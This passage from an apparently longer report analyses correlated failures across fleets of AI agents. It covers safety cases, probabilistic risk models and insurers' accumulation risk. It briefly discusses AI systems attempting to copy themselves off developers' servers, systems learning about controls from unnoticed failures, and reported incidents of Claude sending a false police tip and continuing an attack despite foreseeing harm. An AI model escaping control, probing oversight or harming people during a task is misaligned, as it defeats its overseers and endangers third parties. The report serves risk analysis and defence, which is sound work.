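The check can also raise false alarms. Suppose errors are random, but the agents average ten failures a day on weekdays and three a day at weekends because they do less work then. The mean over the week is 8 and the variance of the daily rate is 10, so the variance-to-mean ratio of the daily counts is (8 + 10)/8 = 2.25. Comparing weekdays only with other weekdays removes the problem.

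### Noticing failures and repairing them

All these calculations assume that the company carries on unchanged after a failure. Clymer and colleagues reject 1 − (1 − p)^n partly because of this assumption. They were writing about safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. If a developer catches one system making a competent attempt to copy itself off the developer's servers, the developer will probably tighten control over all similar systems. In the simplest policy they consider, the developer withdraws every system until the safety case has been approved again.

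What matters under this policy is whether an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. For independent attempts, the chance is

P(succeeds) / (P(succeeds) + P(caught)).

If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, gets caught 19% of the time and otherwise fails unnoticed, the chance of a success before the first capture is 5%. The formula for n independent attempts would give a more than 99.99% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Clymer and colleagues note that their own formula is also too simple, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn about the controls and do better next time. They suggest giving systems some practice attempts before measuring their success rate.

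The developer has no chance to respond between attempts if they happen simultaneously. If all 1,000 systems try at once, and their successes really are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is back above 99.99%. Copies that share a trigger are especially likely to act at the same time, so reacting helps least where shared failures are most concentrated.

On the other hand, a shared fault is easier to repair than random slips, because one correction to the model, its instructions or a tool can remove it from every copy. Over ten years, each of the original fleets would average 36,500 harmful actions if nobody repaired or reversed anything. If the company finds and removes the shared fault after its first bad day, the average for the fleet with that fault drops to about 9,700. If the agents work evenly around the clock and staff stop them within an hour, the first bad day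 brings only about 420 harmful actions. In the invoice example, teaching the agents to check for an existing payment after a timeout could remove up to 43% of the expected loss.

Repair depends on somebody noticing the failure, finding its cause and getting the correction into every copy. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. The obvious cause may also be the wrong one, as when Claude Mythos 5 continued an attack after acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. An update that repairs every copy can also introduce a new fault into all of them.

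Nagaraj and Lee argue that the only way to control irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data, is to make the agent unable to take the action that causes it. They argue that neither detection nor reversal can control such harm. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the action. A company can sometimes make that assumption false, for example by holding a large transfer until a person approves it, but reading a log the next morning cannot undo a data leak.

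### How existing risk models treat dependence

Work on safety cases since 2024 has concentrated on how confident a reader should be in the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that confidence in the main claim depends on confidence in all the claims and evidence beneath it. If a case rests on 20 independent claims, each 99% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is 82%. If the claims may be dependent, that chance could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. Dependence between claims can therefore strengthen a safety case, unlike dependence between safeguards, which usually weakens a system.

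*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) concludes that research on safeguards should often favour a technique with different failure modes over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

A safety case also becomes outdated as the system changes, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for developers to consider a system's capabilities throughout its life. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), guidance on using risk analysis results in safety cases is still underdeveloped.

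*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies probabilistic risk assessment, the method of the reactor studies, to AI. Assessors trace each harm from a feature of the system to its effects on society, and estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it. They choose from bands that mostly span a factor of ten, since a precise figure for an unprecedented event would be misleading. They must also look for hazards that arise from competence as well as incompetence, including the skilled pursuit of a wrong goal.

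The conditional probabilities account for dependence within a scenario, but the headline result is the highest risk level found and does not add up risk across scenarios. Fifty separate scenarios, each with a one-in-1,000 chance, would together have about a 5% chance of producing at least one event, but the headline result would be the same as for a single scenario. A separate table counts the scenarios at each risk level. For clusters of connected scenarios, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, in which arrows link each variable to those that directly influence it.

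In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use such networks to estimate how much AI adds to the harm caused by criminals and other attackers. They multiply the frequency of attempted attacks by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attack causes. The probability of each step in an attack is conditional on the earlier steps. The network can represent a cause that affects several steps, such as the attacker's skill, as a shared "parent" of those steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks.

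The model omits some dependencies. Murray and colleagues treat alternative routes to the same goal as independent, so two routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. If both routes depend on the same skill, the true figure could be as low as 10%. They also leave out the covariance between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. Suppose there is an even chance of either 10 attackers who succeed 1% of the time or 100 who succeed 10% of the time. The expected number of successes is 5.05, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 3.03.

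Murray and colleagues' networks can include a "leak" term, the probability that the harm happens by a route nobody listed. They set this term to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they have not listed every route. With three independent routes at 1% each, the total risk is 3.0%, and a leak of 1% would raise it to 3.9%.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. They say this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. But a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, one with ten has 45, and estimating all the correlations can add more uncertainty than it removes.

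*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas as another option. These functions link variables without changing the probabilities of each one, so an analyst can model dependence without identifying its cause. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours Bayesian networks for deciding when a risk has become unacceptable, but describes their use in managing AI risk as underexplored.

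### How insurers handle accumulated losses

Insurers can go bankrupt by treating connected losses as independent, a danger they call accumulation risk. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 companies a policy against agent failures, and each company has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects claims of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be within about $20 million of that.

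Now suppose the companies are divided equally among three AI providers, and each provider has a 1% chance a year of a fault that causes a loss at all its customers. Expected claims are still $100 million, but there are no claims in 97% of years, and claims total $3.3 billion in most of the others. An insurer that based its premiums on the first few years' claims would probably underestimate the risk.

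These figures are invented, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of actual deployments. It also reports that most of insurers' exposure to agents is hidden in existing policies for cyberattacks, professional errors and general liability, whose prices do not reflect it.

They advise insurers to track how much of their business depends on AI, model catastrophes in which many customers claim at once, and include accumulation risk in the price. Because agents change too quickly for past claims to be a reliable guide, they recommend using performance tests to replace some of the missing data. These tests can help estimate each customer's risk, but testing customers separately would not show how many would fail on the same day.

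Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks that they cannot currently insure, such as losses from a failure at an AI provider. These exclusions protect insurers but leave their customers without cover for some of the largest shared failures. For the most extreme losses, they suggest catastrophe bonds, government support and a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers.

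### Whether the extra work is worthwhile

The most serious objection to summing over failure modes is that the list is never complete. For this reason, participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods give only a lower bound on risk. The random-error model has an advantage here, because an error rate measured in real use includes every failure that somebody noticed, listed or not. An analyst can therefore use each method to check the other. The invoice table predicts 6,291 failures a year. If the company's records show 7,000, the table misses about 10% of them, either because it omits some failure modes or because it underestimates how often others occur. This check works for frequent failures, but neither method will reveal a rare failure that hasn't happened yet.

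Many of the conditional probabilities are guesses, and multiplying them can give a false impression of accuracy. If P(c) could be ten times too high or too low, and P(m | c) three times, their product could be wrong by a factor of 30 either way. Wide ranges at least show this uncertainty. The analyst can vary each estimate to see which ones most affect the result. In the invoice example, changing the rate of misread totals by a factor of two moves the result by at most $20,000, while ten times as many attacks would add $810,000. Jackson and colleagues note that models that give different damage estimates may still identify the same precaution as the most helpful.

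Expert review can catch some bad estimates. Murray and colleagues deliberately altered three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it tested whether one person could spot altered estimates, not whether the unaltered ones were right. Jackson and colleagues see no way to check a model against outcomes for catastrophes that have never happened.

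A practical objection to these methods is the amount of work they require. ATHEANA's reviewers feared that its search for contexts would deter people from using it. In Murray and colleagues' method, one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and combining their lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possible scenarios before any selection. They also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts, which takes far less work. But all five share the model's errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems help to estimate the risks of AI.

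The random-error model is still useful as a quick baseline. It needs only one error rate, and it gives the correct average number of failures if that rate is right for the conditions of use. A company can also quickly estimate the loss if every copy of an agent failed in the same way on the same day. Suppose 1,000 agents suggest titles for internal documents, and a day of useless titles would cost $2,000 in wasted time. That worst case doesn't justify a month of expert work. If the same agents could each send a $50,000 payment, the worst case would be $50 million, and the company would need to know which conditions could cause it.
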